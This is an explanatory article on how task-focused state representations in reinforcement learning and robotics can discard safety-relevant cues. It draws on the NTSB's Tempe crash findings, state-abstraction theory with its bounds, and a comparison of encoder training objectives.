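# Can task-focused representations make agents lose the information they need to act safely in new situations?

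## What is a task-focused representation, and how could it lose a safety cue?

A robot or a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) usually chooses its actions from a compressed version of its sensor data. A learned function called an encoder turns camera images and other readings into a much shorter vector of numbers, called the representation or latent. The representation is task-focused if the encoder is trained to keep information that predicts or earns success on the training task and can discard the rest. The discarded information may include facts that made no difference during training but determine which actions are safe once conditions change.

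### The Tempe crash

In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, a driving system's summary of the road lacked such a fact. A test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo SUV controlled by an automated driving system still in development, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gave its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

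The software put every object it detected into one of four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that category and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, it gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, but the software could extrapolate their movement from their velocity, though only while it classified them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, as if the object had just appeared.

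The log of the crash, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also sets out, shows how these rules worked together.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and left lane |
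| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away until the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. After most changes of category, it had only a single position for her, which gives no direction of travel, so it represented her as it would a stationary object even though she was walking into the SUV's path. When a category lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software still wrongly predicted her direction because it assumed her goal was to follow the lane.

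Engineers designed this abstraction by hand, including the goals and the rule about tracking history; none of it was learned through training. The Tempe crash is therefore evidence that a summary of the world can omit a cue the sensors recorded, and that the omission can matter, but it doesn't show how often learning leads to the same result. The abstraction also wasn't the only cause of the death. The NTSB named the vehicle's operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. If she had been attentive, she would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement in Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors.

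After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's category changes and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The NTSB noted that this version contained other changes too, so we can't tell from the replay how much the restored history contributed. Uber had kept the old rules through a lot of driving. Its fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock.

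### The terms, with a kitchen robot

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) illustrates state abstraction with a dishwashing robot that can ignore the kitchen's wallpaper. Suppose this robot works beside a hob and sometimes puts a clean plastic bowl on the hob when the drying rack is full.

Reinforcement learning usually models such a problem as a Markov decision process. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount. A state $s$ fixes everything that bears on what happens next, such as where the dishes are, how dirty they are, where the arm is and whether the hob is hot. An action $a$ might be lowering the bowl. The transition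 probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that this action takes the kitchen from $s$ to $s'$, and the reward $R(s,a)$ is a number, say one point for each dish that comes out clean. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for every action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and the discount $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight.

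A safety constraint is a separate requirement that specifies a failure set, the states the robot must never enter, such as those with plastic on a hot hob. An action may keep the robot out of the failure set for one more step but leave it unable to avoid failure after that. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore counts an action as safe only if a fixed backup policy (for the kitchen robot, lifting the arm and holding still) can afterwards avoid failure for a set number of steps and end in a region where it can go on avoiding it. The reward need not reflect this constraint. For example, a robot that earns a point for each dish it cleans still gets the point for a bowl that melts after washing.

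The robot has no direct access to the state. Its sensors produce an observation $y = g(s)$, and the encoder $E$ computes the latent $z = E(y)$. When one image doesn't contain enough information, designers give the encoder several recent frames or a network with memory, which supplies the kind of history that Uber's software discarded.

The fiber of a latent is the set of all states that produce it:

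$$\{\, s : E(g(s)) = z \,\}.$$

If kitchens with red and blue wallpaper produce the same latent, they lie in one fiber, and losing the wallpaper's color does no harm. Suppose instead that a hot and a cold hob share a latent. Lowering the bowl onto the hob is then safe in one state of the fiber and dangerous in another, and Mootz and colleagues call the fiber contaminated for that action. A policy whose only input is the latent has to treat the two kitchens alike. It can put bowls on the hob and eventually melt one, or it can avoid the hob even when it is cold.

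A world model combines an encoder with a model of how actions change the latent, so a robot can compute the likely result of lowering the bowl before it moves. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and substitutes the backup policy's action if it predicts a failure. A latent safety filter does this using the latent. A linear probe tests whether a latent contains a particular piece of information in an easily readable form. To test for the hob's temperature, researchers freeze the encoder, collect latents from kitchens with hot and cold hobs, and train a simple classifier, which only adds up weighted entries of the latent, to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the latent contains the temperature in such a form. If it fails, the temperature may be missing, or encoded in a way that is too complex for the classifier to read.

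### Why designers compress

Despite this risk, people discard information mainly because it reduces the number of samples an agent needs to learn. Ten irrelevant on-off features of a kitchen (blinds open or shut, radio on or off) multiply the number of distinct states by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a learner that stored a separate value for each state would need experience of all of them. Images add far more detail, and even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. A neural network does not store states one by one, but it has to learn from data which of those numbers matter, and a good encoder does much of that selection beforehand.

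Irrelevant detail can also mislead a policy. If the radio happened to be on during most of the successful washes, a policy with access to the sound may come to depend on it. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, whose representation should keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the movements of pedestrians, but leave out distractions such as the colour of buildings and the species of roadside trees. On their account, a driving agent that ignores these distractions should transfer more easily to cities where it did not train. That is a safety benefit, and any case against compression has to be weighed against it.

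Planning is also faster. A robot comparing a thousand possible sequences of movements has to predict the outcome of each, and predicting a few dozen numbers per step takes far less computation than predicting whole images.

Echchahed and Castro describe the ideal representation as a balance, because too much information slows learning and too little prevents the agent from ever reaching the optimal policy. But "optimal" here refers to the training reward. If the hob was cold throughout training and the reward counts only clean dishes, the hob's indicator light is as irrelevant to the reward as the wallpaper. An encoder can drop the light, the policy can still reach the highest possible return, and the loss will not show up in any measure of training performance. Even bisimulation, a strict form of abstraction that merges states only if every action gives equal reward and equal chances of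 reaching each merged group, can drop the light if it is applied only to what happened in training.

### Unsensed, dropped and unused cues

A robot may put a bowl on a hot hob for quite different reasons, and someone watching could not tell which reason applied.

The sensors may never have recorded the cue. If the hob has no indicator light and the robot has only an ordinary colour camera, a hot hob and a cold one look the same to the robot. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies this problem with a simulated vehicle that can overheat on a hot plate. In colour images, the vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A safety filter trained on colour images alone behaved short-sightedly, while one that also had infrared images drove the vehicle out of the hot region in time. No training objective could have let the colour-only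 filter detect the heat when it had to act, because the images did not show it.

An encoder can also drop a cue that the sensors recorded. The indicator light glows red in the image, so $g(s)$ differs from $g(s')$, but the encoder maps both observations to the same latent, $E(g(s)) = E(g(s'))$. Mootz and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which the sensors missed the cue. States with the same observation must have the same latent, so every fiber of the whole system (the set of states that share a latent) is a union of sets of states that the sensors already confused. A second encoder with access to the same observation can separate states that only the first encoder merged, but not states that the sensors confused. In practice, the loss is a matter of degree. A neural encoder gives nearly every image its own latent, so two states seldom coincide exactly, but their latents may lie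 so close together that nothing downstream separates them reliably.

The remaining possibility is that the latent contains the cue but the policy doesn't use it. A probe can then tell the latents for the hot and cold hob apart, but the policy lowers the bowl in both cases because the difference never mattered in training. The encoder needs no repair in this case, and training the policy further or adding a safety filter on the same latent might be enough.

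Strictly speaking, only a dropped cue is lost through task focus. The remedy for an unsensed cue is a better sensor, and the remedy for an unused cue is a better policy. Many real failures mix these types, as the Tempe crash did. The woman's earlier positions were a dropped cue, because the sensors had measured them but the software's rules removed them from the prediction. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had placed her in the SUV's path, but that information went unused for a full second because Uber had built in a braking delay to guard against false alarms.

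To find where a safety cue was lost, one has to measure at more than one point. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* uses two tests. The first estimates a lower bound on how much the raw observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label (safe or unsafe), and infrared did far better than colour images. The second checks whether the latent gives the right label after five steps of history. If a cue shows up in the first test but not the second, this suggests that the encoder lost it. The two scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not measure how much was lost.

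### Four kinds of novel situation

None of this need do any harm while deployment resembles training. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, describe the ways in which it can stop doing so as shifts in observations, histories, task context, dynamics or rewards. For questions of safety it is more convenient to sort novel situations into four kinds:

- **New inputs.** The robot meets an object, a viewpoint or lighting outside its training data. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a policy that learned to grasp mugs may struggle with a bottle, which calls for a different grip.
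- **New combinations.** Every element is familiar but they have never occurred together. The robot has worked next to a hot hob and has put bowls on a cold one, and today the rack is full while the hob is on.
- **Changed dynamics.** The same action has a different result, as when a new detergent makes plates slip from a grip that used to hold them.
- **Changed constraint.** The kitchen is the same but the rules are not: the owner asks the robot to leave the antique glasses alone. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a latent safety filter for this case, to which a user can give the forbidden outcome as an image while the robot is running.

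A changed constraint is particularly hard for a task-focused representation to handle because the robot's inputs can look normal. An encoder that gave antique and ordinary glasses the same latent was working correctly by the standards of its training. The shared latent became hazardous when the owner made the request, because the robot could not tell from it which kind of glass it was about to pick up.

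## When is it safe to ignore part of the state?

The encoder that merged antique and ordinary glasses was correct by the standards of its training. The theory of state abstraction makes such standards exact by giving conditions under which an agent can treat two states as one, with proofs of how much return it can lose by doing so. The proofs all assume that rewards and transition probabilities stay as they were when the abstraction was defined, but these may change in a new situation.

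### Five conditions for merging states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) organized the conditions that earlier researchers used into one hierarchy in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (MDPs are Markov decision processes). Most of the conditions use the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action value if the agent behaves optimally after that first action, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ of any action in $s$.

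The strictest condition is model-irrelevance, another name for bisimulation. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes it for two merged states $s_1$ and $s_2$, every action $a$ and every group $G$ as

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

The other conditions are looser. An abstraction that satisfies one condition in this table also satisfies every condition below it, so the lower conditions allow an encoder to merge more states.

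| Type of abstraction | What merged states must have in common |
|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | the reward for every action and the chance of reaching each group |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every action, whatever policy the agent follows on the groups |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | the best action and its value |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance (policy-irrelevance) | the best action |

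The step from $Q^*$-irrelevance to $a^*$-irrelevance matters a good deal for safety. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward includes a penalty for melted bowls, but the drying rack always has room, so the best action is always to use the rack. The best action and its value are then the same whether the hob is hot or cold, so $a^*$-irrelevance lets the encoder merge the two states. $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps them apart because lowering a bowl onto the hob has a lower value when the hob is hot. The last two types don't preserve how bad the inferior actions are, which the robot will need to know when the rack is full.

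*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, shows the same effect in a grid world whose state consists of a colour, a counter and two coordinates. The agent can change the colour, which never helps and incurs a larger penalty the higher the colour's value. It can also change the counter, which always incurs the same penalty. A $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction keeps the colour and both coordinates, an $a^*$-irrelevant one keeps only the coordinates, and a policy-irrelevant one keeps a single coordinate.

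Walsh and colleagues report that under any of the first four conditions, an agent that plans with the merged states finds a policy that is also optimal in the original problem. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, converges to an optimal policy under the first three. Under $a^*$-irrelevance, its estimates may keep fluctuating unless the agent gathers experience with a fixed policy, although the action with the highest estimate is still the best one.

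Policy-irrelevance fails both tests. Merged states share a best action, so an optimal policy on the groups exists, which is presumably why a table in Abel's thesis lists its value loss as zero. But the agent may never find that policy, and a theorem in the same thesis states that policy-irrelevance does not always preserve the optimal policy. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a four-state example with two variables, $X$ and $Y$. From either state with $X=0$, action $a$ gives no reward and leads to a state with $X=1$ where both actions give a reward of 3. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to the other state with $X=1$, where the better action gives only 1. An agent that ignores $Y$ could still get the maximum total of 3 by taking $a$ and then $b$. But ignoring $Y$ also merges the two states with $X=1$, so both first actions appear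 to lead to the same place. Action $b$ then looks better because of its immediate reward, and the agent gets a total of 2.

Even in a fixed environment, which parts of the state are irrelevant depends on the purpose. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. Monitoring for danger is a different purpose, and none of the five conditions involves a failure set.

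### Near matches

With camera images, two states are almost never exactly equivalent, so researchers measure how far they are from being so. The bisimulation metric does this with

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Since $d$ also measures those distances, its definition is circular. One can compute $d$ by starting with $d=0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The first pass picks up differences in immediate reward, the second adds differences one step later, and so on.

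*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) credits this fixed-point construction to Ferns and colleagues. States at distance zero are bisimilar, and the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them. Several deep reinforcement learning methods train an encoder so that distances between latents approximate this metric.

Merging states that are only similar costs some return, and Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the cost. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the abstraction merge states only if their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. Then the policy that is optimal for the merged model, used in the original problem, loses at most

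$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from any starting state. The proof has three steps. Action values in the merged model differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because an error of up to $\varepsilon$ can recur at every step. An agent choosing between two actions may overrate one by that amount and underrate the other, so a single choice costs at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent makes such a choice at every step, which contributes the remaining factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

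With $\gamma=0.9$ the highest possible return is 10, and $\varepsilon=0.01$ limits the loss to 2. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the bound reaches 10 and rules nothing out. With $\gamma=0.99$ it becomes empty at $\varepsilon=0.005$. If the abstraction merges states whose rewards and transition probabilities are similar, the bound that Abel and colleagues prove is much weaker,

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big[1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big]}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

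where $|S|$ is the number of states. For a problem with only 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.00006 before the bound excludes anything. These are worst cases and actual losses may be far smaller, but a designer can't read much reassurance from the formula at the scale of a real robot.

The bounds also concern expected return. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an encoder may merge two states even if an action has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a full unit of reward in one state and no chance in the other. If that loss represents an injury, a safety constraint would need to distinguish the two states, even though the expected loss is small.

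### A corridor with floor mats

An invented example shows what happens to these guarantees when the environment changes. On each trip, a delivery robot chooses between corridor A, which carries a penalty of 2, and corridor B, which carries a penalty of 3. On a fraction $q$ of trips, there is a spill in corridor A, visible to the robot's camera before the robot chooses. During training, floor mats made the spill harmless, so it changed neither the penalties nor how the trip ended. The states "spill" and "no spill" were therefore bisimilar, at distance zero in the metric above, and the encoder merged them. The trained policy always took corridor A, which was optimal.

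The building's owner then removes the mats. A spill now makes the robot fall with probability 0.3, and a fall costs 100, so corridor A with a spill has an expected cost of $2+0.3\times100=32$. Take $q=0.1$:

- The old policy still always takes corridor A and pays $2+0.1\times30=5.0$ per trip on average.
- The best policy on the merged latent can't tell when there is a spill. It has to choose one corridor for all trips, and the better choice is B, at 3.0.
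- A policy that sees the spill takes corridor B only when it has to, and pays $0.9\times2+0.1\times3=2.1$.

The old policy loses 2.9 per trip compared with the policy that sees the spill. Retraining the policy while leaving the encoder alone recovers 2.0 of this, the difference between 5.0 and 3.0. The other 0.9 is beyond the reach of any policy on that latent, however long it trains. Abel calls this second part the value loss of an abstraction, the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy that the abstract states can express:

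$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s_0)\big],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ ranges over the policies that act on the groups and $s_0$ is the starting state. With the mats in place the loss was zero.

The split between the two losses depends on how common spills are.

| Share of trips with a spill | Old policy | Best policy on merged latent | Policy that sees the spill | Recovered by retraining | Not recoverable |
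|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 17.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 14.00 | 0.50 |

When spills are common, most of the damage comes from the outdated policy, but when they are rare, retraining the policy doesn't help. If only one trip in a hundred has a spill, corridor A still has the lower average cost for a robot that can't see it, so the best policy on the merged latent keeps using A, and the robot falls on 3 trips in every 1,000. If a safety constraint forbids any risk of falling, the robot has to take corridor B every time, at an average cost of 3.00, while a robot that sees the spill would average 2.01 and never fall.

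None of this contradicts the theorems. They guarantee that merging the two states loses no reward under the rewards and transitions that defined the abstraction, and removing the mats changed the transitions. Recomputing the bisimulation metric for the bare floor raises the distance between the two states from 0 to 30, the difference in the expected penalty for taking corridor A, and a strict bisimulation then separates them. But recomputing the metric requires data from the bare floor, including data from falls.

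Getting such data is a recognised requirement in the theory. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They use a coefficient $C$, the largest factor by which any policy could make a state-action pair more frequent than it is in the records. In their guarantee, the number of samples the agent needs grows in proportion to $C$. They also prove that, without some restriction on the dynamics, no choice of data makes learning feasible with a reasonable number of samples. The guarantee carries over to state abstraction because one of the algorithms they analyse amounts to planning in a model estimated from the merged states. However, $C$ only compares policies within one environment, so it could be small if the robot had driven through every spill a thousand times while the mats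 were there, even though the records would contain no falls.

### Why an objective that penalises information drops the spill

In practice, nobody checks a bisimulation condition for every pair of images. Designers can instead train an encoder with an objective that puts a price on information. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is the classic form. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another on average. If $S$ is the state, $Z$ the latent and $Y$ the target that the latent should help to predict, such as the return, the encoder minimises

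$$I(S;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term is the number of bits used to describe the state, and $\beta$ sets how many of those bits one bit of information about the target is worth.

Now split the state into the spill $H$ and everything else, $U$. Suppose that spills occur independently of $U$, and that once $U$ is known, the spill adds nothing to the prediction of $Y$. Both hold in the corridor while the mats are down. The description cost then separates into two parts:

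$$I(S;Z)=I(U;Z)+I(H;Z\mid U).$$

Suppose an encoder keeps some information about the spill, and we replace the real spill in its input with a made-up one, drawn at random with the same frequency. The statistical relation between $Z$ and $U$ stays the same, and since $Y$ depends on the state only through $U$, so does the information about the target, $I(Z;Y)$. But $I(H;Z\mid U)$ drops to zero, because the made-up spill is independent of the real one. The altered encoder predicts just as well with fewer bits, so the original can't have been optimal, whatever the value of $\beta$. At $q=0.1$, an exact record of the spill takes 0.47 bits per trip and adds nothing to the second term.

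The argument needs both suppositions, because a hazard that is independent of $Y$ on its own can still help predict $Y$ in combination with other variables. If a valve has to be open for half of a robot's jobs and closed for the other half, its position alone may not predict success, but it is very informative once the job is known, so a good encoder will keep it. The latent can also keep partial information about a hazard through a correlation. If spills are more common on rainy days and the latent keeps the weather because rain affects the task, the policy still gets a weak warning.

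The proof also describes only the minimum of the objective, and training may stop well short of it. If the objective does not penalize the encoder for retaining information, it favors neither dropping information about the spill nor keeping it.

Rosas's method of 2026 belongs to the same family. It rests on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much one can compress something at a given level of error. In place of a prediction target it uses a distortion $\bar\Delta$, the average distance between each pair of state and action and the pair that stands for it after compression. The objective is to minimise

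$$I(\bar S;S)+\lambda\, I(\bar A;S,A\mid\bar S)+\beta\,\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar A$ are the compressed state and action and $\lambda$ sets the price of information about actions. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when its remaining learning error is about as small as the error due to the abstraction. In tests on problems small enough to list every state, Rosas found near-optimal performance under substantial compression.

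Raising $\beta$ to get a finer representation would not have helped the delivery robot in training. With the mats down, merging the two states adds no distortion, so a higher $\beta$ does not make the encoder separate them. Merging them would add distortion on the bare floor, but situations that are rare in the data have little weight in the average. Rosas derives conditions under which the averaged distortion still controls the worst case.

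### Carrying an abstraction over to the next task

Jong and Stone wanted agents to learn in one task which variables they could ignore in the next. Their test problem was a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. The state has four variables: the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The destination doesn't affect what the taxi should do until the passenger is on board.

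To discover this automatically, they ran Q-learning 25 times and then, for states along 20 sample trips, tested statistically whether a single action was best regardless of a variable's value. A simple rule-learning program turned the results into general rules about where the taxi could ignore each variable. It found the rule about the destination, but it also produced a false rule that a taxi in the rightmost column with a passenger on board can ignore its north-south position. Going left is usually the best move there, but if the passenger is bound for the landmark in the top right corner, a taxi without its north-south coordinate can't detect when it has arrived.

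A wrong rule of this kind is one reason not to delete the variable in the next task. The four-state example above gives another, since deleting a variable can stop an agent from learning the optimal policy even if the variable was correctly found to be policy-irrelevant. Jong and Stone also point out that variables that are irrelevant individually may not be irrelevant together, as when one duplicates the other. For example, a kitchen robot with both an indicator light and an infrared reading of the hob could do without either one. A designer who tested them one at a time and deleted both would leave the robot unable to tell that the hob is hot.

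They let the agent choose whether to use each abstraction by wrapping it in an option, a packaged behaviour that the agent selects like a single action. While the option runs, the agent ignores the variable. Otherwise, it has the full state and all its ordinary actions. The option ends when the agent leaves the region where the abstraction applies. It also ends with probability 0.01 at every step inside the region, so the agent can escape a bad abstraction. The agent learns the value of each option from experience and stops choosing those that do worse than its ordinary actions.

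On 10-by-10 grids with randomly placed walls, an agent with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than one without them, even though it had more values to estimate.

This remedy has two limits for safety. It works only if the full state remains available, and a robot that acts on a task-focused latent has no fuller state to go back to. The agent also discovers that an abstraction is bad by getting less reward with it. In the corridor without mats, a robot following the old policy falls on 3% of trips, so a robot learning this way would first fall after about 33 trips on average, and would probably fall several times before it changed corridors. Jong and Stone's guarantee concerns the policy the agent eventually reaches, so it doesn't rule out these falls.

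Training on several tasks before discarding anything is more cautious. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a variable if it was relevant in any of the source tasks. They state guarantees for when there are many source tasks, but acknowledge that the selected variables may be insufficient if there are few source tasks or the new task is rare. This limitation applies to rare hazards. If one building in a hundred has no floor mats, a random sample of 100 buildings has a 37% chance of including no such building, and the algorithm would then discard the spill variable.

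Later research looks for abstractions that don't depend on one task's reward. Stone's (2023) talk *Abstraction Discovery* goes from policy-irrelevance to task-independent abstractions based on causal dynamics, meaning which variables influence which others. These abstractions should help when the reward changes. It is less clear that they help when the dynamics change. The mats stop the spill from affecting the robot's movement as well as its reward, so an abstraction based on causal dynamics could leave out the spill too.

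Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, prove that an encoder gives a bisimulation in every environment of a family if it keeps every causal ancestor of the reward, meaning each variable that affects the reward directly or through other variables at later steps. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but the encoder also has to keep their velocities because these determine future positions and angles. The theorem assumes that the differences between environments do not affect the reward. New wallpaper satisfies this assumption, but removing the mats violates it. The spill would count as an ancestor only if the causal graph included the mats as a variable and the robot trained in some buildings with mats and some without.

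## Which training objectives discard which information?

An encoder is trained to minimize a loss, which pushes it to separate two states only if merging them would increase that loss. The common losses fall into four families, according to what a network has to compute from the encoder's output, the latent: the observation, the reward, the agent's own action, or the next latent.

### Reconstruction

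An autoencoder adds a second network, the decoder $D$, which rebuilds the observation from the latent. Training minimises the squared error over all pixels,

$$\|D(E(y))-y\|^2.$$

A reconstruction objective gives every pixel the same weight, whether or not it matters to the agent. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a divided freeway. An autoencoder produces a different latent for every arrangement of cars on the far side, although the divider keeps those cars from reaching the agent. Encoding them slows learning, but the information would be useful if a car came through the divider.

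An autoencoder can lose small cues when its reconstruction error weights every pixel equally. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, an indicator light of 3 by 3 pixels takes up about 0.2% of the picture, so leaving it out hardly changes the error. Wallpaper takes up far more, so a latent of limited size will encode the wallpaper first. Lamb and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, and it merged positions that looked alike. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that a variational autoencoder, a widely used probabilistic version of the autoencoder, keeps enough information for control if it reconstructs the observation perfectly, but not necessarily otherwise.

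### Reward and value prediction

A network can instead predict the immediate reward from the latent and the action, or the return $G_t$, with the losses

$$\big(\hat R(z_t,a_t)-r_t\big)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\hat Q(z_t,a_t)-G_t\big)^2.$$

When the network is trained to predict cost, the size of a cue in the image no longer matters. For the delivery robot on the bare floor, a spill raises the expected cost of corridor A by 30. If 1% of trips have a spill and the latent omits it, the network can only predict the average cost, which raises its mean squared error on trips through corridor A by $0.01\times0.99\times30^2\approx 8.9$. Training therefore strongly favors keeping the cue, even if it is rare and covers only a few pixels. With the floor mats down, a spill doesn't change the expected cost, so omitting it adds no error.

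Predicting returns also preserves cues that affect the reward later, but only for actions that occur in the data. If the kitchen robot always used the drying rack in training, its records contain no return for lowering a bowl onto a hot hob. If the reward never varies, these losses can't teach the representation to tell states apart. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, point out that bisimulation then merges all states into one, so when rewards are rare, the representation doesn't help the agent find its first reward.

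### Inverse dynamics

Inverse dynamics needs no reward. A network looks at two successive latents and guesses which action the agent took between them, with the loss

$$-\log \hat P\big(a_t\mid E(y_t),E(y_{t+1})\big).$$

To tell whether a robot arm moved left or right, the network needs the arm's position before and after the move, and it can ignore the wallpaper.

A one-step inverse model can also discard part of the arm's position. For example, a robot might step left or right along a corridor with positions numbered 1 to 6, while the latent holds only the remainder when the position is divided by three. A step right always moves the remainder forward in the cycle 0, 1, 2, and a step left moves it back. If the robot bumps into an end wall, the remainder stays at 1 on the left and at 0 on the right. The model can therefore predict every action correctly, but positions 1 and 4 share a latent,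 so a policy using it can't distinguish the left end of the corridor from the middle. Efroni and colleagues call this over-abstraction. On Lamb and colleagues' arm, a one-step inverse model merged three positions, as their theory predicted.

Losing information about things the agent doesn't move matters more for safety. Rakelly and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a simple video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 transitions under random actions, trained encoders with several objectives, froze them, and trained a reinforcement learning agent on each latent. The agent doesn't control the fruit, so the inverse objective doesn't train the encoder to represent it. Agents with that latent learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return, and a decoder trained to read the fruit's position from the latent made large errors. Adding coloured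 circles to the background widened the gap. The paper compares the fruit to a traffic light. A car doesn't control the light's colour either, so a policy using such a latent might drive through a red light.

Predicting the immediate reward as well does not solve the problem. In Rakelly and colleagues' proof, two states have the same immediate reward, but taking the same action in each leads to different rewards later. Similarly, the agent in the fruit game gets no reward until it catches or misses the fruit, when it is too late to move the paddle.

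### Methods that filter out exogenous features

For another group of researchers, the loss of uncontrollable features was the goal. Efroni and colleagues describe an agent walking through a park, whose camera records ducks, ripples, swaying trees and people in the background. They split the state into an endogenous part $s$, such as the agent's position, and an exogenous part $e$, and assume that the two evolve separately:

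$$P(s',e'\mid s,e,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,P(e'\mid e).$$

The exogenous part must not affect the task either. An encoder that keeps only the endogenous state $s$ can then ignore every combination of ducks and passers-by. The algorithm trains a classifier to predict which sequence of actions led to an observation, and drops one of two sequences if the classifier can't tell them apart. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of endogenous states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones.

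Lamb and colleagues turned this idea into a method for neural networks, called AC-State. It predicts the first action from the current latent and the latent $k$ steps later:

$$-\log \hat P\big(a_t\mid E(y_t),E(y_{t+k}),k\big).$$

Looking further ahead separates positions 1 and 4 in the corridor. If the robot starts at position 1 and is at position 4 three steps later, it must have gone right each time, but if it is back at position 1, it may have gone left first. An encoder that gives the two end points different latents can therefore predict the first action better. To remove information that doesn't help predict actions, AC-State adds a bottleneck that favours the encoder with the fewest distinct latents among those that predict actions equally well. On the robot arm, with a television, flashing lights and moving toys nearby, it recovered the nine positions and ignored the distractions.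 In a simulation of nine mazes with an agent in each, it kept the position of the agent whose actions it predicted and discarded the positions of the other eight.

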